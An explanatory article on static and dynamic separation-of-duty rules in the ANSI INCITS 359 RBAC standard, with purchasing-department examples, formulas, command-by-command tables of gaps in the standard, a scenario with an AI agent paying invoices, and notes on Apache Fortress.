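# Static and dynamic separation of duty in the ANSI INCITS 359 RBAC standard, applied to AI agent sessions

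## What are roles, sessions and separation of duty?

Separation of duty divides a sensitive task among several people so that no one can complete it alone. ANSI's *Role Based Access Control* (2004), the American national standard known as ANSI INCITS 359, gives its purpose in clause 5.3 as ensuring that fraud and major errors cannot occur unless several users deliberately collude. The standard applies this old business principle to role-based access control (RBAC), in which permissions belong to roles, such as cashier or supervisor, and users get permissions by holding roles. Static separation of duty (SSD) limits which roles an administrator may assign to the same user. Dynamic separation of duty (DSD) lets a user hold conflicting roles but limits which of them the user may activate at the same time.

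Clause 5.3 covers failures of omission as well as commission. A clerk who forgets to check a delivery can cost a company as much as one who steals from it, and in either case a second person might notice. In *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, the 2001 draft that the standard developed from, Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues describe the aim as ensuring that no individual has enough authority within the system to commit fraud alone.

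Users can still collude. The remedy in clause 5.3 is to give the separate tasks to people with different skills or divergent interests, who are less likely to conspire. This is advice on staffing, which the functions specified in clause 6 do not enforce. They count the roles a user holds or has active, but do not test whether two users would gain from each other's dishonesty. A company could make one spouse the requester of expenditures and the other the approver without breaking the rule.

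### Users, roles and sessions

In the ANSI standard, an object is any resource under access control, such as a file, a printer or a database row. An operation is something a program does to an object on the user's behalf, such as reading or deleting it. A permission is approval to perform an operation on one or more protected objects. A role is a job function within an organisation, together with the authority and responsibility that go with it. A user is a party who receives roles, though the 2004 text limits the term to human beings "for simplicity reasons".

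An administrator maintains one list of which users hold which roles and another of which permissions each role carries. Both are many-to-many, so one user can hold several roles and several roles can carry the same permission. Roles mainly make administration easier. Ferraiolo and colleagues point out that when an employee moves to a new job, the administrator removes one role and assigns another. Without roles, the administrator would have to find and revoke each of the employee's old permissions, then grant the new ones individually.

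A user must open a session and activate an assigned role in it before using that role's permissions. Administrators assign roles, and an assignment may last for years, while users activate roles in the course of a day's work. Each session belongs to exactly one user, but a user may have several sessions open. The roles active in a session at a given moment form its active role set. In the standard's notation, the permissions available in a session `s` are the union of `assigned_permissions(r)` over every role `r` in `session_roles(s)`.

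The function `CreateSession` opens a session with an initial set of active roles, all of which the user must already hold. `AddActiveRole` and `DropActiveRole` change that set during the session. `CheckAccess` takes a session, an operation and an object, and returns true if at least one role active in that session has the permission. Roles that the user holds but has not activated do not affect the result. An accountant who is only looking up a supplier's address can therefore leave the payment role inactive, so a typing mistake will not send a payment. Security engineers call this least privilege, meaning that a user should never have more power than the current task needs.

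Annex B.1, an explanatory annex, makes clear that a conforming product must let a user exercise the permissions of several roles at the same time, which excludes products that allow only one active role. Ferraiolo and colleagues conceded that this requirement might be too strong for a minimal model. They thought it suited organisations with hundreds or thousands of roles, but perhaps not those with a few dozen. Allowing only one active role at a time would, as a crude side effect, stop a user from acting as requester and approver at the same moment. Because the core of the standard rules out that restriction, an organisation that wants this protection has to add a dynamic separation of duty rule.

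### Four components, one of them mandatory

The standard packages its features in four components, each with a definition in clause 5 and a set of functions in clause 6.

| Component | Clauses | What it adds | Required for conformance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core RBAC | 5.1 and 6.1 | Users, roles, permissions, assignment and sessions | Yes |
| Hierarchical RBAC | 5.2 and 6.2 | Senior roles that inherit the permissions of junior roles | No |
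| Static separation of duty | 5.3.1 and 6.3 | A limit on the roles that one user may hold from a given set | No |
| Dynamic separation of duty | 5.3.2 and 6.4 | A limit on the roles from a given set that may be active together in one session | No |

A role hierarchy saves repetition by letting roles inherit permissions. If every employee needs to read the staff directory, the administrator can attach that permission to a junior role called Employee and let the other roles inherit it. A general hierarchy lets a role inherit directly from several others, while a limited one allows only one immediate descendant, which gives a simpler tree. Hierarchies complicate separation of duty because a user may inherit a conflicting role that nobody assigned. Annex A.5 therefore requires a product that offers both the optional hierarchy and static separation components to use the version of the static rule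 that accounts for inherited roles.

Clause 2 requires a conforming system to comply with all of the core functions in 6.1. Everything in 6.2 to 6.4 is optional, depending on what the application needs, so a product can conform to the standard without enforcing any separation of duty. This is deliberate, since Annex A.5 expressly allows that the core alone may be enough for some environments.

Separation of duty is optional because of how the drafters chose the standard's features. Ferraiolo and colleagues admitted a feature only if it was well understood in the research literature and at least one commercial or reference implementation already had it. They also recognised that vendors do not all build the same features. Mandatory separation of duty would have excluded many of the existing group-based systems that the core was meant to accommodate. INCITS's *Requirements for the Implementation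 and Interoperability of Role Based Access Control* (2011), a companion standard, acknowledges that RBAC products may implement even the optional components only in part. A buyer can therefore learn very little about how a product handles conflicting powers from a claim that it conforms to INCITS 359. The buyer also needs to know which components the product includes and whether anyone has written rules for them, because a separation component has no effect until someone defines role sets in it.

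### From workshop paper to current edition

David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) formalised RBAC in 1992, and vendors including IBM, Sybase and Siemens began developing products based on their model in 1994, according to NIST's archived project page, *Role Based Access Control*. The market still lacked an agreed definition of which features RBAC included. Sandhu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (2000) proposed one at a workshop in Berlin in July 2000.

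Their model had four cumulative levels, called flat, hierarchical, constrained and symmetric RBAC. A vendor could reach the constrained level only by also meeting the requirements of the hierarchical one. The same paper sketched a looser alternative in which constraints and symmetry were separate features in no fixed order, and later drafts moved further in that direction. By August 2001, Ferraiolo and colleagues had replaced the levels with the four components in the journal version, so that a product could offer separation of duty with or without a hierarchy. They called this version a public draft and warned readers not to treat it as final.

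The InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS) received this second version on October 15, 2001, for fast-track processing. Public review ran from November 16 to the end of that year and led to editorial and some substantive changes. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) approved the standard on February 3, 2004, according to the title page, though NIST gives the adoption date as February 11. NIST also cites an estimate by the research institute RTI International that RBAC covered most users in enterprises of 500 or more by 2010.

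A revised edition, INCITS's *Role Based Access Control* (2012), followed on May 29, 2012. As of June 2026, ANSI's web store listed the 2022 reaffirmation of that edition, INCITS 359-2012 (R2022), as the most recent version, with no amendments or corrections. The store lists INCITS's 2017 reaffirmation as historical.

Clause numbers throughout are from the 2004 edition, whose full text is available. The 2012 changes appear modest where the two editions can be compared. ANSI's *Role Based Access Control (RBAC), INCITS 359* quotes the current edition's definition of a role, which is identical to the 2004 definition. The scope clause of ANSI's *Role Based Access Control* (2012), the same revised edition under its other publisher's name, keeps the division into a reference model and a functional specification. It also adds a paragraph on constraints that matters for what follows. The standard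 covers only constraints that a system can evaluate within its own RBAC environment, and these deal only with separation of duty and cardinality (how many roles or users a rule allows). A separate standard, RBAC Policy-Enhanced, covers constraints that depend on outside information and may change in real time.

### A purchasing department with an agent

Purchasing is the usual setting for examples of separation of duty, since every purchase moves money to an outsider and the paperwork passes through several hands. The US government's guidance on purchase cards, in a chapter called *Separation of Duties*, requires that no one person be responsible for an entire card transaction. ANSI uses purchasing too: clause 5.3.1 imagines an organisation that forbids any one user to hold three of "the four roles that represent the purchasing function". The standard does not name the four, so the names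 here are a choice made for illustration:

- The Requester asks for goods and places the order once it has approval.
- The Approver agrees to the spending.
- The Receiver confirms that the goods arrived.
- The Payer releases the money against the supplier's invoice.

An employee who holds all four roles can order laptops from a fake supplier, approve her own order, record a delivery that never happened and pay the invoice, and all the documents will be consistent. If the Receiver role belongs instead to a colleague who checks the storeroom, she can succeed only if he helps her or is careless.

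Under the University System of Georgia's *Business Procedures Manual*, the same employee should in no circumstances have authority to issue a purchase order, match the evidence of receipt, match the vendor's invoice and authorise payment. This is clear enough for an auditor, but a programmer needs to know whether the rule forbids only the combination of all four powers or any two of them. A separation rule in the standard's form has to specify this, because it pairs a set of roles with a number.

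In *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990), Nash and Poland described a similar department, where clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them and supervisors authorise payment. They observed that, in practice, an officer with nothing else to do will enter invoices when the clerks fall behind, and a supervisor may verify a particularly complicated one. But an officer never verifies an invoice he entered himself. A fixed allocation of people to jobs would forbid the harmless substitutions along with the dangerous ones, so there is a practical case for having a dynamic check as well as a static one.

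The department might also use an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools to reach a goal. A conventional payment program follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance, while an agent may receive only the instruction to clear the week's invoices and work out the steps as it goes. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre, describes the attraction for businesses as "autonomous decision-making with limited human supervision". Guidance on how to identify such agents and decide what they may do is still in draft, as in the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026).

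The department's agent reads each incoming invoice, compares it with the order and the Receiver's record, and posts the payment if all three agree. A straightforward invoice takes about four tool calls, which are requests to outside systems: one to read the invoice, two to look up the records and one to post the payment. If a delivery note is missing, the agent may start a subagent, a second agent that does part of the task, to search the mailbox for it. The agent runs for days at a time and takes instructions from several staff members, some Requesters and some Payers.

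The agent presents an access token with each tool call. The token is a time-limited credential that the receiving system accepts as proof of permission, whoever holds it. `CheckAccess`, however, takes a session as its first argument, and every session in the standard belongs to one user. Somebody has to decide which session the call belongs to and whose roles are active in it before the accounting system can apply the standard to the agent's payment.

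## How is static separation of duty enforced when roles are assigned?

An administrator assigns roles before any session opens, and static separation of duty takes effect at that point. A rule consists of a role set `rs` and a number `n`, and it forbids any user to hold `n` or more of the roles in the set. Clause 5.3.1 puts this in terms of groups of roles:

`for every (rs, n) in SSD and every t ⊆ rs with |t| ≥ n: ⋂ assigned_users(r), over all r in t, = ∅`

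`SSD` is the collection of rules in force, `t` is any group of roles drawn from `rs`, and `assigned_users(r)` is the list of users who hold the role `r`. In words, if a group contains `n` or more roles from the set, no user may appear on the lists of all of them. Li, Byun and Bertino, in *A Critique of the ANSI Standard on Role Based Access Control*, give an equivalent that starts from the user and is easier to apply:

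`for every (rs, n) in SSD and every user u: |assigned_roles(u) ∩ rs| < n`

Testing a user means counting the roles in `rs` that she holds. The two formulas are equivalent because a user holds `n` roles from `rs` exactly when she appears on the user lists of `n` of those roles.

The number `n` must be at least 2 and no larger than the number of roles in the set. With `n = 1`, nobody could hold any role in the set, and with `n` larger than the set, no assignment could ever break the rule. Each rule has a name, which, under Annex A.3.1, is meant to indicate the business process concerned. The system uses the name only as an identifier, so it doesn't check that the roles in a rule named "purchasing" cover purchasing.

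### Why a set and a number

In earlier RBAC models, these rules covered pairs of roles that no user could hold together. ANSI calls that definition "overly restrictive", both in the size of the role set and in the combination of roles that counts as a violation. In the standard's purchasing example, no user may hold any three of the four roles, and rules about pairs can't express that policy. Forbidding all six pairs would stop users from holding even two roles, and forbidding only some would still block pairs that the policy allows.

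Li, Tripunitara and Bizri show in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* that a rule against holding any three of four roles is equivalent to four smaller rules, each forbidding one particular trio, so the larger role set only makes the policy shorter to write. But if a policy forbids a user only from holding all of three or more roles, no collection of rules with a smaller `n` (the number of roles a user may not hold together) matches it exactly. Any such collection that enforces the policy also refuses some assignments the policy would permit.

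An organisation can therefore choose how strict to be by setting `n`. The most lenient setting makes `n` equal to the size of the set, so a user may hold every role but one. The strictest, `n = 2`, allows each user only one role from the set, which Ferraiolo and colleagues call a strong deployment.

### The commands that carry the check

Clause 6.3.1.1 replaces the core version of `AssignUser`, the command that gives a user a role. The core version requires that the user and the role exist and that the user does not already hold the role. The replacement also requires that every static rule still be satisfied after the assignment. To check this before making the assignment, the system provisionally adds the user to the new role's list of users, then examines every group of exactly `n` roles from each rule's set. If any user is on all `n` lists in a group, the command is invalid and the user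 does not get the role.

Checking a new role assignment against the static separation of duty rules takes little computation. As Li, Tripunitara and Bizri point out, a new assignment can cause a breach only for the user who receives it, so the system needs to check only that user's roles. The work grows with the number of roles and rules, but not with the number of users.

Administrators create and change the rules with other commands. `CreateSsdSet` takes a name, a role set and a number. `AddSsdRoleMember` adds a role to an existing set without changing the number, and `SetSsdSetCardinality` changes the number. The system accepts each command only if current assignments satisfy the resulting rule. If six employees would violate a proposed rule, an administrator must first remove roles from all six with `DeassignUser`.

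The benefit is that every rule in the system always holds for every user. But a company with years of accumulated assignments cannot use a new rule to block new violations until it has cleared up the old ones.

Loosening a rule is much easier, because `DeleteSsdSet` requires only that the rule exists, and `DeleteSsdRoleMember` fails only when the set would become smaller than `n`. None of these commands identifies the administrator who issues it, so the specification does not define who may delete a rule. Li, Byun and Bertino note that a proposal for the standard to cover the administration of RBAC was declined, and they think this was probably right because researchers had not reached a consensus. An administrator with access to all the commands could delete the purchasing rule, give herself the conflicting roles, use them, drop them and then create the rule again. `CreateSsdSet` would succeed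 because it checks only the assignments that exist when she runs it.

Clause 6.3.1.2 does not change the session functions. `CreateSession` and `CheckAccess` never evaluate the static rules, so protection depends entirely on keeping forbidden combinations out of the assignment list.

### Three of the four purchasing roles

The purchasing department starts with no assignments. Its administrator creates the standard's example rule and begins to give out roles.

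| Step | Command | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `CreateSsdSet(purchasing, {Requester, Approver, Receiver, Payer}, 3)` | Accepted | Nobody holds any of the roles |
| 2 | `AssignUser(Ana, Requester)` | Accepted | Ana has one of the four |
| 3 | `AssignUser(Ana, Approver)` | Accepted | Ana has two |
| 4 | `AssignUser(Ana, Payer)` | Refused | Ana would have three |
| 5 | `AssignUser(Ben, Receiver)` | Accepted | Ben has one |
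| 6 | `AssignUser(Ben, Payer)` | Accepted | Ben has two |
| 7 | `SetSsdSetCardinality(purchasing, 2)` | Refused | Ana and Ben already have two each |
| 8 | `CreateSsdSet(own_orders, {Requester, Approver}, 2)` | Refused | Ana holds both |
| 9 | `DeassignUser(Ana, Approver)` | Accepted | Ana is back to one |
| 10 | `CreateSsdSet(own_orders, {Requester, Approver}, 2)` | Accepted | Nobody holds both |
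| 11 | `AssignUser(Ana, Approver)` | Refused | The `own_orders` rule forbids it |
| 12 | `AssignUser(Ben, Approver)` | Refused | Ben would have three of the four |
| 13 | `AssignUser(Chloe, Approver)` | Accepted | Chloe has one |

After step 3, Ana can order laptops and approve her own order. The purchasing rule does not prevent this because it only counts roles, so it treats Requester with Approver the same as Requester with Receiver. The standard's rationale, in Annex B.3, gives a role that requests expenditures and a role that approves them as its example of two roles to keep apart. The department needs a separate rule for that pair, with `n = 2`, which it adds at step 10. From then on, an assignment must satisfy both rules. The purchasing rule alone would have allowed step 11.

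Steps 11 and 12 leave the department without an Approver until Chloe arrives, but Ana and Ben could have filled all four roles themselves. If Ben had given the Receiver role to Ana and become Approver, each would have held two roles and neither would have held the forbidden pair. Ben could then have both approved spending and released the money, so a department that wants to prevent this needs a third rule.

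When the process changes, the department can use `AddSsdRoleMember` to add a role to the purchasing rule. Suppose it creates a Supplier Clerk role, which can add new suppliers, and wants the rule to cover it. If Ben already holds that role, the system refuses the change, because he would then have three roles from the set and `n` is still 3.

### How many people a rule requires

The size of the role set and the number `n` determine how many people would have to collude to complete a process that needs all `m` roles in the set. The rule allows each user at most `n − 1` of these roles, so `k` users can cover at most `k(n − 1)`. They can complete the process only if `k(n − 1) ≥ m`, so the smallest number of users is `m/(n − 1)`, rounded up. That many are enough because the administrator can assign the roles in batches of up to `n − 1`.

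For the four purchasing roles, `n = 2` requires four conspirators and `n = 3` requires two. The most lenient setting, `n = 4`, also requires two, since 4/3 rounds up to 2. Tightening the rule from 4 to 3 therefore doesn't increase the number of conspirators needed, but it does limit how two of them can divide the roles. Under `n = 4`, one could hold three roles and need the other only for the fourth, whereas under `n = 3` each must hold exactly two.

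No value of `n` applied to all four roles gives a minimum of three people, which a company might well want. The purchasing example in Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, taken from earlier work by Clark and Wilson, requires at least three users for the four steps and never allows the same user to order goods and authorise payment. By their calculation, a rule with a given `n` needs a set of `(k − 1)(n − 1) + 1` roles to require at least `k` users, which is the same inequality solved for the size of the set. With `k = 3` and `n = 2`, this gives three roles, so the company can apply the rule to Approver, Receiver and Payer and leave out Requester.

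This rule would stop Ana from being both Approver and Receiver even if Ben were the only Requester and Chloe the only Payer, although that arrangement already takes three people. Leaving out a different role would block other acceptable assignments. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri prove that no set of static rules can exactly enforce a minimum number of people that is greater than two but smaller than the number of roles. A company with such a policy has to accept some refusals that the policy does not require.

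The calculation assumes that the process needs every role. If the accounting system pays all approved orders automatically, a Requester and an Approver are enough, and under `n = 3` Ana can hold both roles. The calculation also assumes that no two roles share a permission that the process needs. In the example organisation of Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, the Engineering and Quality roles can both place orders, while Finance authorises payment. A rule that separates Engineering from Finance still lets Quality staff hold the Finance role, so the organisation needs a second rule to separate Quality from Finance. The result is a number of users, so a person with two accounts counts twice, and the same problem arises when an AI agent has its own account.

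The rules apply only to the roles a user holds now, so `AssignUser` can give a user a role that conflicts with one he has given up. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri describe the equivalent problem with permissions. A user, Bob, places an order, loses the permission to order, and then receives permission to authorise payments. He can now pay for his own order, although he never had both permissions at once. To prevent this, they suggest clearing all of a user's open orders out of the system before changing his permissions, or keeping a record of who did what on those orders. The standard's commands do neither, so a manager who transfers staff between purchasing roles has to arrange one or the other separately.

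### Inherited roles

Role hierarchies provide another way around the basic rule. Suppose the department creates a senior role, Purchasing Manager, which inherits from both Requester and Approver, and assigns Dana only that role. Dana satisfies the basic rule because she is assigned neither of the roles in `own_orders`, but she can use the permissions of both.

For systems with role hierarchies, clause 5.3.1 therefore replaces assigned users with authorized users. A user is authorized for a role if she holds it or any role senior to it. The test becomes `|authorized_roles(u) ∩ rs| < n`. Dana is authorized for two roles in `rs`, so her assignment is a violation.

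Under this definition, a change to the hierarchy can create a conflict without any new assignment. Suppose Dana holds Purchasing Manager, which inherits only from Requester. An administrator then runs `AddInheritance(Purchasing Manager, Approver)` to make Purchasing Manager inherit from Approver too. Clause 6.3.2.1 adds a static check to this command, and the system refuses it because Dana would become authorized for both Requester and Approver. If Purchasing Manager had no members, the command would succeed, and the system should refuse the first attempt to assign someone to the role.

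The standard's formulas do not fully enforce this. The formula for `AssignUser` adds the new user to the role named in the command, but not to the roles below it. When an administrator assigns Dana to Purchasing Manager, which is not itself in the `own_orders` set, the formula adds her to neither Requester nor Approver, so the check finds no violation. Similarly, the formula for `AddInheritance` adds the senior role's users to the junior role named in the command, but not to any roles that the junior role inherits. In both cases the standard's prose requires the rules to hold after the change, so a change that breaks them would be refused. A programmer should follow the prose, because a literal copy of the formulas would allow conflicts that the hierarchical version is meant to prevent.

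Annex A.3.1 adds the restriction that roles in the same hierarchical chain cannot belong to the same static role set. With `n = 2`, an Approver role that inherited from Requester could not have any members, because every Approver would be authorized for both roles, which the rule forbids.

Enforcement also depends on how a product implements inheritance. Li, Byun and Bertino distinguish two kinds and recommend that products always implement both. In the first, a senior role gains the permissions of its junior roles. In the second, users of the senior role also become authorized for the junior roles. If a product implements only the first, Dana can request and approve through a senior role without counting as a Requester or an Approver, so the static rule fails even with correct formulas.

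### Permissions added after the rule

A more serious gap can arise even without a hierarchy. After step 13, nobody in the department holds both Requester and Approver. The administrator now runs `GrantPermission(purchase_order, approve, Requester)`, perhaps to clear a backlog while Chloe is on holiday. Under clause 6.1.1, this command is valid if the permission and the role exist. Clause 6.3 redefines certain functions for static separation, with and without hierarchies, but `GrantPermission` is not one of them, so the system accepts the command without checking any separation-of-duty rule.

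Ana can now approve her own orders. She still holds one role from `purchasing` and one from `own_orders`, so every static check would pass even if the administrator reran them all. The calculation of how many people must collude is also no longer valid, because Requester and Approver now share a permission. If an administrator attached every purchasing permission to a single role, no static rule could stop a user with that role from completing the process alone.

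Li, Tripunitara and Bizri trace the problem to a confusion between an objective and a mechanism. The objective is that no group smaller than a given size should have all the permissions for a sensitive task. The mechanism, a static rule, applies to roles, so whether it achieves the objective depends on which permissions those roles carry. Because the standard calls the rule itself "separation of duty", people can easily assume that the objective has been met. Even if an administrator understands the objective when she writes the rule, later changes to permissions can make the rule useless.

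The standard applies static separation of duty only to user assignments. Researchers had proposed constraints on operations and objects as well, but the drafters left these out because Ferraiolo and colleagues saw no consensus on them in 2001 and knew of no commercial product that implemented them.

Clause 6 leaves developers free to add features, so a vendor could put a check into `GrantPermission`. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri discuss one option from earlier research, complete exclusion, under which a permission that belongs to either of two mutually exclusive roles cannot belong to any other role. This would have blocked the grant to Requester. It would also cause problems in purchasing, where Requesters and Approvers both need permission to read the order, because only one of the two roles could have it.

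The alternative is to test the objective directly. No known method does this quickly in every case, but the test is easy when the aim is only to stop one person from acting alone. For each user, the system collects the permissions from all her roles and checks whether they include everything the task requires. This check finds anyone with permission both to place an order and to approve it, whichever roles the permissions came from. The standard defines a function, `UserPermissions`, that returns a given user's permissions, but Annex A.1.3 makes it optional, so a conforming product might not include it.

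## How is dynamic separation of duty enforced when roles are activated?

While static rules limit the roles that a user may hold, dynamic rules limit the roles she may have active together in a session. A dynamic rule has the same form as a static one, a role set `rs` and a number `n` with the same limits. Clause 5.3.2 defines it like this:

`for every (rs, n) in DSD, every session s and every t ⊆ rs: if t ⊆ session_roles(s), then |t| < n`

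`DSD` is the collection of dynamic rules in force, and `session_roles(s)` is the active role set of the session `s`. The formula considers every group `t` of roles that belong to `rs` and are all active in the session, and it requires each group to have fewer than `n` members. The largest such group contains every active role from `rs`, so it is enough to count that one:

`for every (rs, n) in DSD and every session s: |session_roles(s) ∩ rs| < n`

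Dynamic separation of duty applies the static test to active roles instead of assigned roles. It counts the active roles in each session separately, even if one user has several sessions open.

A user can activate only roles that she holds, so a static rule normally makes the matching dynamic rule unnecessary. If Ana can never hold both Requester and Approver, she can never activate both. An organisation that wants to separate two roles must therefore choose between the two kinds of rule. ANSI acknowledges that a static rule would also keep the roles apart, but argues that a dynamic rule generally gives the enterprise more operational flexibility.

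### The cashier and the supervisor

In the standard's example, a user holds both the Cashier and Cashier Supervisor roles. A supervisor may acknowledge corrections to a cashier's open cash drawer. A cashier who could acknowledge her own corrections could take money from the drawer and hide the loss with a correction. Under a dynamic rule with `n = 2`, the user must drop the Cashier role before she can activate Cashier Supervisor. ANSI expects this to force her to close her drawer before she gains the supervisor's powers.

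However, no function in the standard closes the drawer. `DropActiveRole` only removes the role from the active role set, so a developer has to make the till software close the drawer when the cashier drops her role. Otherwise, she could drop Cashier, activate Cashier Supervisor and acknowledge a correction to her own open drawer without breaking the rule.

Even with the connection, the example depends on the fact that closing a cash drawer removes the opportunity for fraud. Many business records don't work this way. A purchase order that Ana creates as Requester, for example, still needs approval after she drops that role. Chadwick, Xu and colleagues object more generally that dynamic separation assumes conflicts of interest arise only while a user has the roles active at the same time, which is not true of business processes that span several sessions. In purchasing, the assumption also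 fails within a single session.

The standard also intends dynamic rules to support least privilege. A user's permissions change with the task, and she loses them when she no longer needs them, which the standard calls "timely revocation of trust". Dynamic rules serve this more modest aim better than they serve fraud prevention.

### What the session functions check

Clause 6.4.1.2 replaces two of the core session functions. The new `CreateSession` keeps the core conditions of clause 6.1.2 and also requires the session's initial active role set to satisfy every dynamic rule. Annex A.1.2 describes the initial set as a default that the user can change later. If a product activates all of a user's roles by default at login, `CreateSession` will fail for anyone with conflicting roles, so those users need a smaller default set.

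`AddActiveRole` adds one role to an open session. The user must own the session and hold the role, and the role must not already be active there. The version that enforces dynamic separation of duty also counts how many of each rule's roles would be active after the change. If the count for any rule would reach its `n`, the call is invalid and the active role set doesn't change. A user who passes these checks can activate the role without anyone's approval.

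The standard leaves `DropActiveRole` unchanged because removing a role can only lower the number of active roles. `CheckAccess` is also unchanged. It still requires only one active role with the right permission and does not check the dynamic rules. According to Annex A.4.1, the system enforces these rules only when a user activates roles, so `CheckAccess` relies on `CreateSession` and `AddActiveRole` to keep forbidden combinations out of the session.

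`GrantPermission` leaves the same gap in dynamic rules as in static ones. A permission newly granted to a role takes effect at the next `CheckAccess`, even in open sessions, without changing the number of active roles.

With a role hierarchy, `CreateSession` and `AddActiveRole` accept any role for which the user is authorized, including inherited roles. Annex A.2.2 lets the developer decide whether activating a senior role also activates the roles it inherits. The number of active roles counted under the same dynamic separation of duty rule can therefore differ between two conforming products.

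### Ana's session, call by call

When Chloe, the department's only Approver, goes on holiday, the department can cover for her without letting every Requester approve orders. The administrator deletes the static `own_orders` rule and assigns Approver to Ana, who already holds Requester. The `purchasing` rule permits this because Ana then has only two of its four roles. The administrator also runs `CreateDsdSet(order_approval, {Requester, Approver}, 2)`, so Ana can do either job but cannot activate both roles in the same session.

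In this department, only Requesters can create purchase orders and only Approvers can approve them. Ana starts work and decides to order some laptops.

| Step | Call | Result | Active role set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `CreateSession(Ana, {Requester, Approver}, s1)` | Refused, because two roles from the rule would be active | No session |
| 2 | `CreateSession(Ana, {Requester}, s1)` | Accepted | `{Requester}` |
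| 3 | `CheckAccess(s1, create, purchase_order)` | True, and Ana orders the laptops | `{Requester}` |
| 4 | `CheckAccess(s1, approve, purchase_order)` | False | `{Requester}` |
| 5 | `AddActiveRole(Ana, s1, Approver)` | Refused, because the count would reach two | `{Requester}` |
| 6 | `DropActiveRole(Ana, s1, Requester)` | Accepted | `{}` |
| 7 | `AddActiveRole(Ana, s1, Approver)` | Accepted | `{Approver}` |
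| 8 | `CheckAccess(s1, approve, purchase_order)` | True, and Ana approves her own laptops | `{Approver}` |
| 9 | `CheckAccess(s1, create, purchase_order)` | False | `{Approver}` |

The rule worked as written at every step. It stopped Ana from having both roles active at steps 1 and 5, but it did not stop her from using one after the other. `DropActiveRole` replaces the active role set with a smaller one, and the session keeps no record of the old set. After step 7, the set is `{Approver}`, as it would be if Ana had opened the session as an Approver and never created an order. `CheckAccess` cannot distinguish the two cases because it receives a session, an operation and an object, none of which includes the history of Ana's roles.

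A dynamic rule does not reduce the set of operations a user can carry out over a session. Each call to `CheckAccess` needs only one active role with the permission, so Ana can switch to the right role before each operation and do everything she could do with both roles active. Each switch takes one call to drop a role and another to add one, and an AI agent could make both calls itself.

The earlier calculation of how many people must collude therefore does not apply to dynamic rules. If the department replaces its static `purchasing` rule with a dynamic one that uses the same roles and the same `n`, one person can hold all four roles and activate them in turn. Lowering `n` to 2 would make her switch roles more often, but she still would not need an accomplice.

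The rule does help prevent mistakes. While Ana is working as a Requester, she cannot approve an order by clicking the wrong button. A faulty script in her session cannot approve one either, unless it also switches her roles. A company could also ask for a password at each switch or record the switches for an auditor, but the standard requires neither.

Blocking step 8 would require information about the order. Nash and Poland's purchasing officers could verify any invoice except one they had entered themselves, and a system can apply that rule only if it has a record of who entered each invoice. A dynamic rule in the standard contains only role names and a number.

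### New rules and open sessions

Administrators manage dynamic rules with commands that match the static ones, such as `CreateDsdSet`, `AddDsdRoleMember` and `SetDsdSetCardinality`. Under clause 6.4.1.1, these three are valid only if every open session would satisfy the resulting rule. If Ana already had both roles active when the administrator tried to create `order_approval`, the system would refuse the command rather than close her session or remove one of her roles.

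This is usually easier to resolve than the same problem with a static rule, because Ana only has to drop a role or log out. In a large company with hundreds of people at work, though, the administrator may have to wait until evening, and a session that stays open for days can delay the rule as long.

The requirement does not fit well with Annex A.4.1, under which the system enforces dynamic rules only at role activation. A developer who followed the annex literally might leave out the check of open sessions. `CreateDsdSet` would then succeed even while Ana had both roles active, and she could keep using both because `CheckAccess` does not count roles. Clause 6.4.1.1 is safer to follow because its formulas cover every session in the system.

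Relaxing a rule requires no such test. `DeleteDsdSet` is valid whenever the rule exists, and the deletion applies to open sessions from the next call. If the administrator deleted `order_approval` between steps 4 and 5, Ana could add Approver without dropping Requester.

### Removing a role in mid-session

An administrator may take a role away from a user who is using it. The text of clause 6.1.1 lets the product's developer decide what `DeassignUser` then does to the session. But the command's formal schema, written in a mathematical notation called Z, calls `DeleteSession` for every session of that user in which the role is active.

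Suppose the department has restored the static `own_orders` rule and Ana holds only Requester. She has that role active when her manager transfers her to approvals. The administrator runs `DeassignUser(Ana, Requester)`, then `AssignUser(Ana, Approver)`.

| What the product does | Effect on Ana's session | In the prose | In the schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for the session to end normally | Requester stays active until she logs out | Allowed | No |
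| Ends the session | She loses all her active roles and must log in again | Allowed | Yes |
| Inactivates the role | She loses Requester but keeps any other active roles | Allowed | No |

A user can get around the static rule if a role stays active in her session after she loses it. `AssignUser` lets Ana take Approver because she no longer holds Requester, even though Requester is still active in her session. If no dynamic rule covers the pair, she can then call `AddActiveRole` for Approver and have both roles active without ever breaking the static rule. A dynamic rule that duplicates the static one would prevent this by making `AddActiveRole` fail.

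Waiting also conflicts with the core model in clause 5.1, which requires a session's active roles to be a subset of the roles its user holds. After the transfer, Ana's session would still contain a role she no longer holds. The other two options meet this requirement, and inactivating the role is less disruptive because she can continue any work that uses her other roles. None of the options undoes what she did earlier, so her unapproved orders from the morning are still there when she becomes an Approver.

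The prose and schema disagree in the same way about `DeleteRole` and `DeleteUser`. Under the prose for `DeleteUser`, the product may wait for the user's sessions to finish, so a user might keep working for a while after the administrator deletes their account. A buyer who needs to remove access immediately should ask the vendor which option the product uses. `RevokePermission` takes effect at the next `CheckAccess`, but it removes the permission from the role, and so from everyone who uses that role.

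### How Apache Fortress activates roles

Apache Fortress is an open-source access control system written in Java. It stores users, roles and rules in a directory server, a type of database that many organisations use for staff accounts. Apache Directory's *Apache Fortress Overview* describes Fortress as compliant with INCITS 359, and Fortress's functions have almost the same names as the standard's.

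In Fortress, `createSession` logs the user in and activates her roles. Apache Directory's *CreateSession* explains that an application normally supplies a user ID and password and receives a `Session` object containing the active roles. For single sign-on, where the user has already logged in elsewhere, the application can mark the user as trusted and omit the password. The standard's `CreateSession` takes the user's identity as given and does not cover passwords.

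To add a role later, the application calls `addActiveRole`. The conditions in Apache Directory's *Add Active Role* closely follow the standard's, including the requirement that the new role not violate a dynamic separation rule. If activation fails, Fortress raises a `SecurityException`, which the calling program has to handle. Apache Directory lists a specific error code for a dynamic separation failure, `ACTV_FAILED_DSD`, and others for problems such as a session timeout.

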